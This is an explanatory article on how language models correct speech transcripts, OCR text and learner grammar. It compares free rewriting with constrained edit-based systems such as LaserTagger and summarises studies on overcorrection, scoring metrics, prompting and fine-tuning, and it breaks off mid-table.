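# Constrained edits versus free rewriting when language models correct text

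## Two ways for a model to correct a text

Text correction means fixing the mistakes in a text and leaving the rest unchanged. Some mistakes come from machines, as when a speech recogniser transcribes a word wrongly or optical character recognition (OCR) software misreads a scanned newspaper. Others come from people, such as students writing in a second language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become a common tool for correcting text. A user gives the model the faulty text and asks for a corrected version, and the model generates a text in response.

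Leaving correct text alone is harder than fixing the errors. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) says that a system correcting scanned historical documents should restore the intended word forms and must not add, remove or modernise anything. Most of the source text is already right. In the study's noisiest test set, a collection of old German books, about one character in 18 was wrong on average; in a cleaner scan of the same kind of book, it was one in 250. Grammar correction looks similar. In the training data that *Seq2Edits* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2020) used for it, the corrections changed about a tenth of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sentence. A program that changed nothing would therefore get most of each text right, and a model that tends to make unnecessary improvements could introduce many errors.

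### Free generation and constrained reconstruction

A language model writes one token at a time. Given a source text x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole output y with J tokens is the product of those steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_J | y₁ … y_J₋₁, x)

Free generation means choosing y from this distribution with every string allowed. The source text only shifts the probabilities, so the model must write a correct word again to keep it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reproduces each token of a 500-token letter with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that it reproduces the whole letter exactly is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

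In constrained reconstruction the model chooses a list of edits e, and an ordinary program computes the output:

y = apply(x, e)

An edit operation is a single step such as deleting, replacing or keeping a word in the source. Stahlberg and Kumar's procedure for applying a list of these operations is a few lines long. It goes through the source from left to right, copies each stretch marked for keeping, skips each stretch marked for deletion and writes the new token wherever the list supplies one. The procedure is deterministic, so the same source and list always give the same output. The model that produces the list can make mistakes, and the procedure applies bad edits along with good ones.

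A model can produce edits in several ways. It may tag each source word with an operation, pick one transcript from a recogniser's list of candidates, or write freely first. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, sample eight complete rewrites of a sentence from one model and extract the edits with a comparison tool. They then apply to the original only the edits that enough of the rewrites share. Although the model generates freely, the program still builds the final text from the source.

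In a constructed example, a doctor dictates "patient denies chest pain", and the recogniser writes "patient denies chest pane". One edit fixes the note by replacing word 4, "pane", with "pain", and the program copies the other three words. A free rewrite could well produce the same sentence, but it could also produce "patient denies chest pain but reports shortness of breath", which adds a symptom the doctor never mentioned. That sentence reads well and is medically plausible, since the two symptoms often occur together.

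### The reachable set and its ceiling

Writing changes as edits does not by itself protect the text. Stahlberg and Kumar point out that their format "can represent any sequence pair", because a model can delete the entire source and then insert any other text. The invented symptom above can also be written as edits, by replacing word 4 and inserting five words at the end. Protection has to come from restricting which edits the program will accept. Malmi, Dong and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models* about systems that can insert only phrases from a fixed list. Such systems are less prone to hallucination (invented content) because they "cannot produce arbitrary outputs".

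The reachable set is the collection of all outputs that the permitted edits can produce from a given source:

R(x) = { apply(x, e) : e is a permitted list of edits }

The ceiling is the best score that a perfect chooser could get by picking from that set. The dictated note is short enough that both can be worked out by hand. If the program can only keep or delete words, the note's four words give 2⁴ = 16 possible outputs, including the empty one. None of them mentions shortness of breath, but none contains the word "pain" either, so even a perfect chooser leaves at least one error. If the program can also replace "pane" with "pain", the set grows to 2³ × 3 = 24 outputs. It now includes the correct sentence, so the ceiling for this note is a perfect score, but it also includes "patient chest pain", which drops the denial. If the recogniser had written "chess pane", this one replacement would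 not be enough to produce the correct sentence.

Any rule fixed in advance to limit a model's edits will exclude some correct outputs along with wrong ones, because excluding only the wrong ones would require already having the corrected text. Loosening the rule can raise the best accuracy the model can reach, but it also lets in more wrong outputs.

Researchers can measure how well a constrained system would do if it always chose the best option available. *Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019) describes an editing system that can keep words, delete them and insert phrases from a list of 500. For the task of joining two sentences into one, the system could also swap their order. These edits could rebuild 85% of the target texts, which the study takes as an upper bound on exact matches. The trained model matched 53.8% exactly, so about 31 points of its 46-point shortfall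 came from choosing the wrong edits and 15 from the limit on which edits it could make. For grammar correction, with a phrase list of the same size, the edits could rebuild only 40% of the training examples. Speech researchers call the same quantity an oracle score. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, reports the error rate that would remain if someone who knew the answer picked the closest of the recogniser's five best transcripts.

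The set of outputs a system can reach may be small and still include invented content. Fonseca Cacho's system lets a model rewrite the text freely, splits the differences from the source into blocks, and passes each block through an edit gate, which either accepts the change or restores the source text. With n blocks there are at most 2ⁿ possible outputs, and every character in them comes from the source or the rewrite. If the rewrite adds a made-up symptom, some of the possible outputs will contain it.

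### What can go wrong

Invented content is material that neither the source nor the evidence behind it supports. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected examples by simply asking language models to correct speech transcripts. One transcript broke off at "by saying", and the model added a line of dialogue.

Overcorrection is a change to text that was already correct. In the same collection, a model changed "it must remember be one or the other" to "It must be remembered to be one or the other". The original is sound English with commas around "remember". The two categories overlap. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, report a medical transcript in which a model without access to the audio changed the correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". This overcorrection also introduces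 a new medical complaint.

Omission means losing something that belonged in the text. In an extreme case reported by Fang and colleagues, a sentence about putting out a fire came back blank. A blank is easier to notice than a few missing words. Malmi, Krause and colleagues found "in no way responsible" shortened to "responsible", a type of error they saw in both their editing system and the freely writing model they compared it with.

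The last possibility is that the model leaves an error unrepaired, like a "pane" that stays "pane". Sometimes the model replaces a wrong word with another wrong word. In an example from Kudryavtsev and colleagues, a recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal, and a text-only corrector changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. The new error is harder to notice than the misspelling because "oxycontin" is a real drug name.

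### Scoring a correction

To count errors, a scorer first aligns the output with a reference, a text that people have checked. Alignment pairs up the words of the two texts so that the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn one into the other is as small as possible. That smallest number is the Levenshtein distance. Word error rate divides it by the number of words in the reference, and character error rate does the same with characters. For the dictated note the reference has four words:

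| Output | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient denies chest pane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| patient denies chest pain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| patient chest pain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| patient denies chest pain but reports shortness of breath | 0 | 0 | 5 | 125% |

The rate can exceed 100%, because there is no limit on the number of inserted words. It also doesn't reflect meaning, so an obvious slip and a lost denial both score 25%. Counted by characters, the original note has 2 errors in 25 (spaces included), or 8%. "Pane" becomes "pain" through either two substitutions or one insertion and one deletion. There is often more than one such alignment, so the breakdown by type depends a little on the scorer, though the total does not.

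A single rate also hides what the model did. Kudryavtsev and colleagues split any change in word error rate into parts. Repair counts reference words that were wrong in the input and are right in the output. Damage counts words that were right and are now wrong. With W for the number of words in the reference,

improvement = (repair − damage + insertions before − insertions after) / W

For the rewrite with the invented symptom, this gives (1 − 0 + 0 − 5) / 4 = −1. The error rate rises by 100 percentage points, from 25% to 125%, even though the model repaired "pane". The equation holds exactly, but it doesn't count the drug name, which changed from one wrong word to another.

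Grammar researchers usually score edits instead of words. The survey by Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction*, gives the standard definitions. Precision P is the share of the system's edits that match an edit in the reference. Recall R is the share of the reference's edits that the system made. The usual summary is F0.5, which gives precision twice the weight of recall:

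F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose a text has 20 errors. A system that makes few changes might make 10, 8 of them right, so P = 0.8, R = 0.4 and F0.5 = 0.67. A system that makes many might make 40, 16 of them right, so P = 0.4, R = 0.8 and F0.5 = 0.44. The second system fixes twice as many errors but scores much lower. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) explain in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* that this is deliberate, because these benchmarks use learners' writing and count a wrong suggestion as worse than a missed error.

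Under F0.5, a system that changes nothing scores zero, the same as one that makes only bad changes. The boundaries of an edit are also partly arbitrary. Changing "has eating" to "was eaten" can count as one edit or two, and some scorers search for the grouping that best fits the reference. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro got an F0.5 of 78.32 out of 100 on BEA-2019, a standard English test set. Its precision was 82.29, so more than one edit in six didn't match the reference. Some of those edits may have been fine, since a sentence often has several good corrections and a reference lists only a few.

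### Minimal and fluent correction

Whether a change counts as an overcorrection depends on the goal of the correction. Minimal-edit correction makes the fewest changes needed to remove the errors from a text, while fluency correction also makes the text sound natural to a native speaker. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) shows both on one learner's sentence, "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". The minimal correction changes "such well" to "so well" and "drag" to "dragged". The fluency correction produces "such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it", which is better writing but would score lower under a minimal-edit metric.

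Fluent rewriting can also change what a text means. Napoles and colleagues compared four systems and found that the one people ranked highest changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences examined. For example, it turned a learner's complaint about advertising and unplanned purchases into "First, please let me buy something bad".

The standard is different again for transcripts and scans, where the correct text is what someone said or printed. If a speaker made a grammatical mistake, it belongs in the transcript, and a model that fixes it has introduced an error.

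The ceiling also depends on the references used for scoring. Bryant and colleagues note that word-by-word edits sometimes fail to capture fluent rewrites that span several words. For the same sentences, a list of permitted edits can therefore have a high ceiling against minimal references and a low one against fluent references.

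## What free rewriting does to correct text, and whether instructions prevent it

A model that rewrites a text freely has to reproduce everything that was already right. Kudryavtsev and colleagues measured how often models fail to do this in speech transcripts by splitting word error rate into repair, damage and insertions. They also tested whether the model does less harm when it is given the recording.

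### Correct transcripts that became wrong

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts both audio and text. Gemini corrected its own first transcript of each recording, called the draft, and a transcript from a separate speech recogniser. It corrected each transcript once from the text alone and once with the recording as well, which makes four conditions. In a fifth condition, the control, Gemini transcribed the recording again without seeing any transcript. The comparison covered 2,260 synthesised Russian utterances on scientific subjects, 270 utterances from Russian audiobooks and 284 English medical dictations.

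The break-rate is the share of error-free transcripts that came back with at least one error:

| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's transcript, text only | Recogniser's transcript, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

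Without the audio, Gemini introduced errors into an eighth to a third of its own correct drafts. It changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" in this condition, but left the phrase alone when it had the audio. Both are ordinary medical complaints, so only the recording can show which one the doctor dictated.

Text-only correction did the most damage to rare technical words. On the synthetic recordings, Gemini's drafts contained 69.0% of the technical terms that the researchers had marked, and correction lowered this to 66.1%. Word error rate roughly doubled, from 2.4% to 5.1%, while character error rate almost quadrupled. This pattern is consistent with a model replacing whole words, since a misspelling would change only a letter or two.

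Some of the breaks are trivial, because the count includes pure spelling differences. The percentages for the two sets of natural recordings are rough, because those sets contain few error-free transcripts. In the synthetic set, 79% of the drafts were already perfect, so a corrector could do little except introduce errors.

Word error rate alone would have hidden most of what correction did to the drafts. On the medical dictations, text-only correction lowered the error rate by 0.88 percentage points, even though it broke one correct draft in eight. Correction with the audio lowered it by a similar amount, 0.79 points, because the audio had large effects that nearly cancelled out. Compared with text-only correction, using the audio reduced damage by 1.72 points, but it also reduced repair by 0.74 points and left 1.08 points more insertions in place.

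Of the 182 extra words in the medical drafts, 77 were halves of terms such as "post operative", which the reference writes as one word, so a more lenient scorer could reverse the comparison. But some of the lost repairs were real. For example, Gemini correctly changed "forxa" to Forxiga, a diabetes drug, when it had only the text, but left the error in when it also had the audio.

The audio helped more when the transcript came from the separate recogniser. Damage fell again, and this time repair rose as well. In the medical dictations, repair rose from 2.06% to 3.31% of the reference words. One repair changed "see you soon" to "seizure". Kudryavtsev and colleagues hypothesise that Gemini had already processed the recording to write its own draft, so processing it again added little information, while another system's transcript gave it something new to compare.

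The prompts also differed between conditions, because a text-only prompt has to mention that there is no recording. The text-only prompts were stricter. One told the model to leave a fragment unchanged if unsure, and the other not to add or delete words. Stricter wording should have reduced damage, so it probably doesn't explain why damage was higher without the audio. It could explain part of the difference in repair, since replacing "see you soon" with "seizure" broke the rule against deleting words. The control condition suggests that wording matters a lot. Gemini's second transcription differed from its first only in the prompt, and it lowered the medical error rate by 2.53 points, more than any of the four kinds of correction did.

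Access to the audio greatly reduced overcorrection in one model, but it is not a general safeguard. Voxtral, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), rarely edited. From text alone, it reduced the errors in only 1.5–3.8% of its faulty drafts, against 24.2–27.8% for Gemini. It therefore did little damage that audio could prevent, and adding the audio lowered damage in some comparisons and raised it in others. GPT Audio had both the recogniser's transcript and the recording, but it still raised the error rate by more than eight points on two of the three sets, where it introduced errors into 21.3% and 31.4% of the correct transcripts.

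### Damage that builds up over repeated edits

People often send the same document through a model many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated this with pairs of instructions, the second of which reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A model that made no mistakes would reproduce the original document. Each step ran in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, and ten round trips made a sequence of 20 edits.

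The test covers 52 fields, including Python code, crystallography, recipes and sheet music. The documents are a few thousand tokens long, and the model also receives related files that it does not need. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the document's contents with those of the original. If the original recipe has 200 g of butter, 0.2 kg counts as the same amount, but 800 g counts as an error.

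After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 and GPT 5.4 71.5. Across all 19 models, the average score fell by about half. These three models had scored between 94 and 97 after the first round trip, so a user who checked only that result would have had little warning of the later decline. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping it at 98 or above. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

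Laban and colleagues found that most of the loss came in sudden drops. A model would reproduce a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points in one. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of all the degradation, though 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs finished without one. If every copied token carried the same small, independent risk of error, documents would instead degrade slowly and evenly. Longer documents also degraded more, with GPT 5.4 finishing at 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on documents of 10,000.

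Weaker and stronger models also failed in different ways. The researchers counted the elements in each document, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, before and after a round trip. Weaker models lost points mainly by dropping elements, while the strongest models kept most of them but introduced errors into their content. These errors are harder to catch, because a recipe with the wrong amount of butter still looks complete, while one with a missing ingredient is visibly shorter. The researchers also had GPT 5.4 rate how well the restored documents matched the originals. Where the two were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the program's scores, and language model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

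Proofreading would probably cause smaller losses than these. The edits in this test rearrange whole documents. Splitting, merging and sorting into categories were among the hardest edits, and small local changes were easier. The models are also improving fast. GPT-4o scored 14.7 on the test, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which let the models change part of a file instead of rewriting all of it. All four scored lower with the tools than without them. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4. But the setup did not require the models to use the tools for small edits. GPT 4.1 relied on code alone for 10% of its tasks and wrote the files out directly for 75%, while GPT 5.4 used the two methods about equally. The researchers describe their setup as basic,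 and they excluded tasks that a short program could complete alone. These results are a reason not to rely on editing tools that a model is free to ignore, but they provide little evidence about systems that prevent the model from rewriting the whole file.

Small edits can also go wrong when a program applies them. In the common search-and-replace format, the model quotes the passage to be changed and supplies the new version. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) reports a test with 97 edits constructed to be correct, so any failure had to come from the format. Eleven failed, all because the quoted passage occurred more than once in the document.

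### Where free rewriting helps

Free rewriting can help a great deal when the source text is bad enough. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) transcribed by hand 94 passages from Swiss newspapers printed between 1762 and 2001. They then ran five OCR programs on the scans and had ten language models correct the results. The prompts included worked examples and limits on length, but the models wrote out the corrected text in full.

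The best models made large improvements. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the character error rate by 44.5% on average across the five OCR programs, and Qwen3.7 Max cut the word error rate by 61%. The largest gain was on text from EasyOCR, an open-source program whose output had the most errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered that text's word error rate from 53% to 12.6%.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the quality of the source matters so much. Let e be the share of words that are wrong at the start, r the share of those that the model repairs, and d the share of correct words that it damages. Leaving insertions aside,

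improvement = e × r − (1 − e) × d

The model repairs more words than it damages as long as d, the share of correct words it damages, is below r × e / (1 − e), where e is the share of words that were wrong in the original text and r is the share of those it repairs. If half the text is wrong and the model repairs half of the wrong words, it can damage up to half of the correct words before the result gets worse. If 2% of the text is wrong, the same repair rate allows it to damage only about 1% of the correct words. EasyOCR's output was close to the first case, and Gemini's drafts of the synthetic Russian speech, with an error rate of 2.4%, were close to the second.

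The weaker models in the Swiss test fit this pattern. By character error rate, GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, both improved the output of the three OCR programs with the most errors and made the two cleanest worse. Qwen3 32B raised the error rate of Apple's OCR software from 3.66% to 4.80%, which Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute to small models adding text instead of following the instructions. Yet Qwen3 32B lowered the word error rate for all five programs. The two rates can move in opposite directions because correcting one wrong letter can fix a whole word but only one character, while an added phrase adds many character errors.

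The model's knowledge of the language matters too. Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, tested models from 2024 on eighteenth-century English books and on Finnish newspapers from 1836 to 1918. GPT-4o reduced the character error rate by 58% in English and by 12% in Finnish. The best open model in English, Llama 3.1 70B, reduced the error rate by 39% in English but raised it by 47% in Finnish. All six open models raised the error rate in Finnish, which none of them officially supported.

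The English result for Llama also depended on trimming the model's output. Llama tended to introduce its answer with something like "Here is the corrected text:" and end with a list of its changes. The 70B model's raw output was 54% worse than the English source text. Kanerva and colleagues used a program to align each output with the source and cut everything before the first match and after the last. After this step, the same output was 39% better than the source. The program cannot remove anything the model invents in the middle of a passage, but it removes a common kind of addition with almost no extra work.

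Whether a model appears to have improved a text can depend on how the output is scored. Old English books use the long s (ſ), and old Finnish texts often have w where modern Finnish has v. GPT-4o tended to write the modern letters, and the scorer counted the old and new forms as the same. When it counted them as different, GPT-4o's improvement fell from 58% to 35% in English, and in Finnish a 12% improvement became a 10% deterioration. The stricter figures matter for an archive that wants its text exactly as printed, but modern spelling may be fine for a search engine.

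### Telling the model to change less

The easiest remedy for overcorrection is an instruction. Karpo and Chernodub tested several instructions on essays by learners of English. In their plain prompt, they told the model to fix all grammar and spelling mistakes and to copy the sentence if it had none. In a stricter prompt, they added "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase."

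With the stricter wording, Claude Opus 4.6's precision rose from 57.6% to 70.2%, and its recall fell from 51.1% to 30.7%. For every 100 edits in the reference, the model made about 89 under the plain prompt, 51 of which matched, and about 44 under the strict prompt, 31 of which matched. The stricter wording therefore removed about 25 edits that did not match the reference and 20 that did. The model's F0.5 barely changed, from 56.2 to 55.8. The other six models gained between 1 and 11 points of F0.5, but their recall also fell.

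The best prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 added eight worked examples and a list of 25 kinds of grammatical error that the model was allowed to fix. It raised recall back to 41.3% and kept precision at 66.5%. The list of error types improved the results of Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lowered those of the other four commercial models, including GPT-5.4.

A prompt that works for one model does not always work for another. Karpo and Chernodub tuned a separate prompt for each of several model families, trying about a hundred versions for each. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3 Flash, which specified what to fix and what to leave alone, worked well for Gemini and slightly improved Claude Sonnet's score. But with the same prompt, the small open model Qwen3-8B almost stopped correcting. Its recall fell to 6.8%, from 30.2% with the initial prompt used before tuning.

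Models also break rules that leave no room for judgement. In *LLM-Assisted LDPC Decoding via Syndrome-Verified Semantic Priors*, Park, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to repair text garbled in radio transmission. Each character stood for a fixed group of bits, so the corrected text had to have exactly as many characters as the original. Their prompt allowed the model to replace characters but not to insert, delete, reorder or paraphrase. They report that the model "frequently violates this constraint". In their example, "our interests" arrived as "omy Y.tarests", and the model changed it to "my interests", which is one character too short.

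The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, and Park and colleagues don't say how often it broke the rule. Their explanation for why it did still applies to models of this kind, although newer ones follow instructions better. These models write in tokens that cover varying numbers of characters, so they have no reliable way to keep count. The system does not depend on the model following the rule, because a program aligns the two texts and tests the proposed changes against the error-checking code in the transmission.

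A similar failure occurred in the medical dictations. The text-only prompt for correcting the recogniser's transcripts included an instruction to keep any word that looked unfamiliar but sounded plausible. The recogniser had transcribed the doctor's "oxiconazole" as "oxyconosol", which fits that description because the two words sound almost identical. Gemini still replaced it with "oxycontin".

Overcorrection can also fall without any change in the instructions. Karpo and Chernodub found that models edited less when a single request contained many unrelated sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched with one sentence per request and 50% with 120. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 44% to 81%. Precision rose but recall fell, so F0.5 changed little, though for the strongest models it was slightly higher at 15 sentences per request than at other sizes.

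The larger batches left many errors uncorrected. Staruch and colleagues found that about a third of the sentences in this test set need no correction. If Qwen3-8B returned 81% of all the sentences unchanged, then at least 48% had errors and received no edit. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a model handling many sentences at once has less attention available for stylistic changes and concentrates on the clearest mistakes, but they did not test this. They ran each setup only once.

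### Training the model to leave text alone

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, offers more control than a prompt. Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Earlier developers of grammar correction systems often removed error-free sentences from the training data because their models made too few corrections. Large language models tend to make too many, so the researchers kept those sentences and added more by reusing each corrected sentence as an example that needs no change. For instance, they paired "Alice have a cat" with "Alice has a cat", then paired "Alice has a cat" with itself.

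Training only on sentences with errors gave a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 58.8%. Including the error-free sentences from the original data raised precision to 69.0% and lowered recall only slightly, to 57.1%. Adding the extra unchanged pairs brought a smaller gain in precision, to 71.4%, and a larger drop in recall, to 53.4%.

They then separated the two lessons. In the final stage of training, the model first saw only sentences with errors and afterwards only correct ones. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, worked like a dial during that last part:

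| Learning rate on correct sentences | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 65.9% | 58.2% | 64.2 |
| 0.0000002 | 69.3% | 56.1% | 66.2 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.6% | 48.7% | 66.8 |
| 0.0000004 | 77.5% | 40.2% | 65.3 |
| 0.0000005 | 79.7% | 24.8% | 55.3 |

The results are very sensitive to the dial setting. Moving from the third setting to the fifth raised precision by six points but cut recall by about half. Staruch and colleagues say that anyone using the method with another model or dataset would have to tune it again.

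A larger version of Gemma 2, trained in the same way, reached an F0.5 of 78.70 on the BEA-2019 test set, the best result for a single model when it came out. Karpo and Chernodub later came within 0.4 points of it using only Gemini 3.1 Pro and a tuned prompt. The two systems had almost identical precision, at 82.28% and 82.29%. On this kind of text, careful prompting of a strong model now works about as well as specialised training.

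Some of the edits that didn't match the reference may reflect mistakes in the reference. Staruch and colleagues checked a sample from three training and development sets and estimated that at least 5–6% of the human corrections contained mistakes, mostly errors that the annotator had missed. A model that fixes such an error loses points for it. Still, both methods only make unwanted edits less likely, because the model can still write anything.

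### Detect, correct, verify

A longer procedure can catch some of what a single instruction misses. Fang and colleagues built one for speech transcripts after collecting the ways in which models went wrong with a simple request to correct the text. They sorted the failures into seven types:

- ignoring the instruction, as when a model answered "where is the nist hotel" with an apology for being unable to answer
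- adding a phrase such as "This answer is:" before the text
- continuing the text with invented material
- returning nothing
- repeating a word over and over, as in "hostess two two two two"
- fixing the speaker's grammar
- replacing a wrong word with another wrong word, such as "hask" with "task"

They class the first six as failures of faithfulness to the input and only the last as a factual error.

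Their procedure has three stages. The model first judges whether the transcript contains an error, and if it finds none, the program keeps the transcript as it is. Otherwise, in the second stage, the model locates the suspicious word, works out how it sounds, lists words with a similar sound and picks the one that fits the context. For "he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", it considers "breed", "bled" and "brand" and chooses "breed". It repeats this stage until it is confident or reaches a limit on attempts. In the last stage, the model checks that the answer has the right format and that every step of the reasoning is complete. If the answer fails this check, the program restores the original transcript.

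The researchers added these parts one at a time, using the model DeepSeek-V2 on AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings. The figures are percentages of the characters in the reference:

| Method | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.65 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 5.06 |
| Simple prompt | 9.76 | 4.56 | 38.76 | 53.10 |
| + error detection | 4.71 | 1.62 | 2.10 | 8.19 |
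| + step-by-step correction | 5.41 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 7.05 |
| + repeated attempts | 4.02 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 4.89 |
| + final check | 4.00 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 4.69 |

The simple prompt made the transcripts ten times worse, mostly by adding text. Error detection removed most of that damage because it kept the model from changing sentences it judged to be fine. But the transcripts were still worse than the uncorrected ones until the researchers added repeated attempts. The full procedure lowered the error rate by 0.37 percentage points and used about four times as much input and three times as much output as the simple prompt.

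The improvement came entirely from fewer substitutions, while deletions and insertions both rose after correction. GPT-4o gave better results overall, but it also increased insertions. On the harder half of LibriSpeech, a set of English audiobook recordings, it lowered the word error rate of one version of the recogniser from 8.77% to 8.38% but raised insertions from 0.90% to 1.26% of the reference words. Fang and colleagues report results for 17 combinations of model, recogniser settings and recordings, counting the two halves of LibriSpeech separately. In all 17, insertions rose while the total error rate fell. They attribute the added and missing words mainly to hallucination.

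In the DeepSeek-V2 test, the model flagged 2,043 sentences as faulty, and 1,568 changed versions passed all the checks. Of these, 383 turned a faulty sentence into a fully correct one, and 98 broke a sentence that had been correct. That is about one broken sentence for every four fully fixed, although some of the other changes fixed some of a sentence's errors.

The last check has two weaknesses. The model that made the mistake also does the checking, still without access to the recording. The check also accepts or rejects the sentence as a whole, whereas an edit gate decides on each change separately. If a sentence contains one good repair and one invented word, the check can only keep both or reject both.

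## Predicting edits and applying them by rule

Systems that correct a text by predicting edits are called text-editing models. In 2019, Malmi and colleagues at Google introduced an influential one, LaserTagger, which is the system with the 500-phrase list. Later systems kept its basic design but loosened the limits on what the model can insert.

### One tag for each word

LaserTagger gives every source word one tag, which keeps or deletes the word and can also insert a phrase from a fixed list in front of it. With 500 phrases on the list, the model chooses among about 1,000 tags, while a model that writes freely chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

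To build the list, a program compares each source text in the training data with its target and finds their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Any stretch of the target outside that series is an added phrase. The program counts how many pairs contain each added phrase and keeps the 500 most common. For grammar correction these include "the", "a", "to" and "in", and for joining sentences they include "and", "because" and "although".

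Malmi and colleagues proved that finding the best list is computationally intractable. They considered adding phrases one at a time, always taking the one that made the most new targets reachable, but this works badly for phrases that are used together. An opening bracket alone makes almost no target reachable, because a sentence that needs one also needs the closing bracket. Choosing the most frequent phrases avoids this problem.

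The program then turns each training pair into tags by reading both texts from left to right. If the next word is the same in both, it tags the source word "keep". If the words differ, it checks whether the target has a listed phrase followed by the current source word. If so, it tags the word "keep" with that phrase in front. Otherwise it tags the word "delete" and moves on to the next source word.

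With a full stop added, the dictated note reads "patient denies chest pane." The first three words match the target, so they get "keep". "Pane" gets "delete". The full stop gets "keep" with "pain" added before it, if "pain" is on the list. If it isn't, the program reaches the end of the source without rebuilding the target and drops the pair from the training data.

The model learns to predict these tags. It reads the whole source with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and a small additional network then assigns the tags. The faster version chooses each tag independently, while the more accurate one also uses the previous tag.

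Malmi and colleagues illustrate the last step by joining two sentences, "Dylan won Nobel prize. Dylan is an American musician."

| Source | Tag |
|---|---|
| Dylan | delete |
| won Nobel prize | keep each word |
| . | keep, and swap the two sentences |
| Dylan | keep |
| is | delete, with a comma in front |
| an American musician | keep each word |
| . | delete, with a comma in front |

The program puts the second sentence first and applies the tags, which gives "Dylan, an American musician, won Nobel prize." Only the two commas are new. The swap is a special tag for this task, where about a tenth of the examples need the sentences reversed. Without that tag, the share of outputs that exactly matched the target fell from 53.8% to 46.4%.

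### What the phrase list leaves out

Coverage, the share of training targets that the tags can rebuild, varied widely between the four tasks that Malmi and colleagues tried:

| Task | Coverage with 500 phrases |
|---|---|
| Summarising short texts | 89% |
| Joining sentences | 85% |
| Correcting grammar | 40% |
| Splitting sentences | 31% |

The limit is serious for grammar correction. Function words such as "the" and "to" fit on a list of 500, but learners also misspell and misuse thousands of other words, and each correct form would need its own entry.

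The low figure for splitting sentences may matter less than it appears to. The examples came from Wikipedia's edit history, and Malmi and colleagues suspect that editors often made unrelated changes while splitting a sentence. A tagger loses little if it can't reproduce those changes. LaserTagger matched 15.2% of the targets exactly, against 15.1% for a comparable model that wrote freely.

The 89% figure for summaries is doubtful. Mallinson, Severyn and colleagues (2020), in *Felix*, calculated LaserTagger's coverage of the same collection of summaries as 16.7%, also with 500 phrases. Their figure for joining sentences agrees with the original. The two teams must have prepared or counted the summaries differently, so the 89% is weak evidence that summarising suits this method.

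A short list also lets a person read through the phrases and change the list before anyone uses the system, as Malmi and colleagues point out in a later tutorial on text-editing models. For instance, a hospital could remove "not" from the list so that the tagger could never insert it, although the tagger could still delete a "not" that the doctor had dictated.

### How much training data free writing needs

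LaserTagger had its clearest advantage when training data was scarce. For grammar correction, Malmi and colleagues trained it on nine-tenths of a set of 4,384 faulty sentences with corrections. They compared it with a free-rewriting model that also started from BERT. They also quoted the score of a much larger free-rewriting system by Grundkiewicz and colleagues, which was the best entry in the competition that supplied the data.

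| System | Extra training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free model | none | 6.1% | 14.1% | 6.9 |
| LaserTagger | none | 47.5% | 25.6% | 40.5 |
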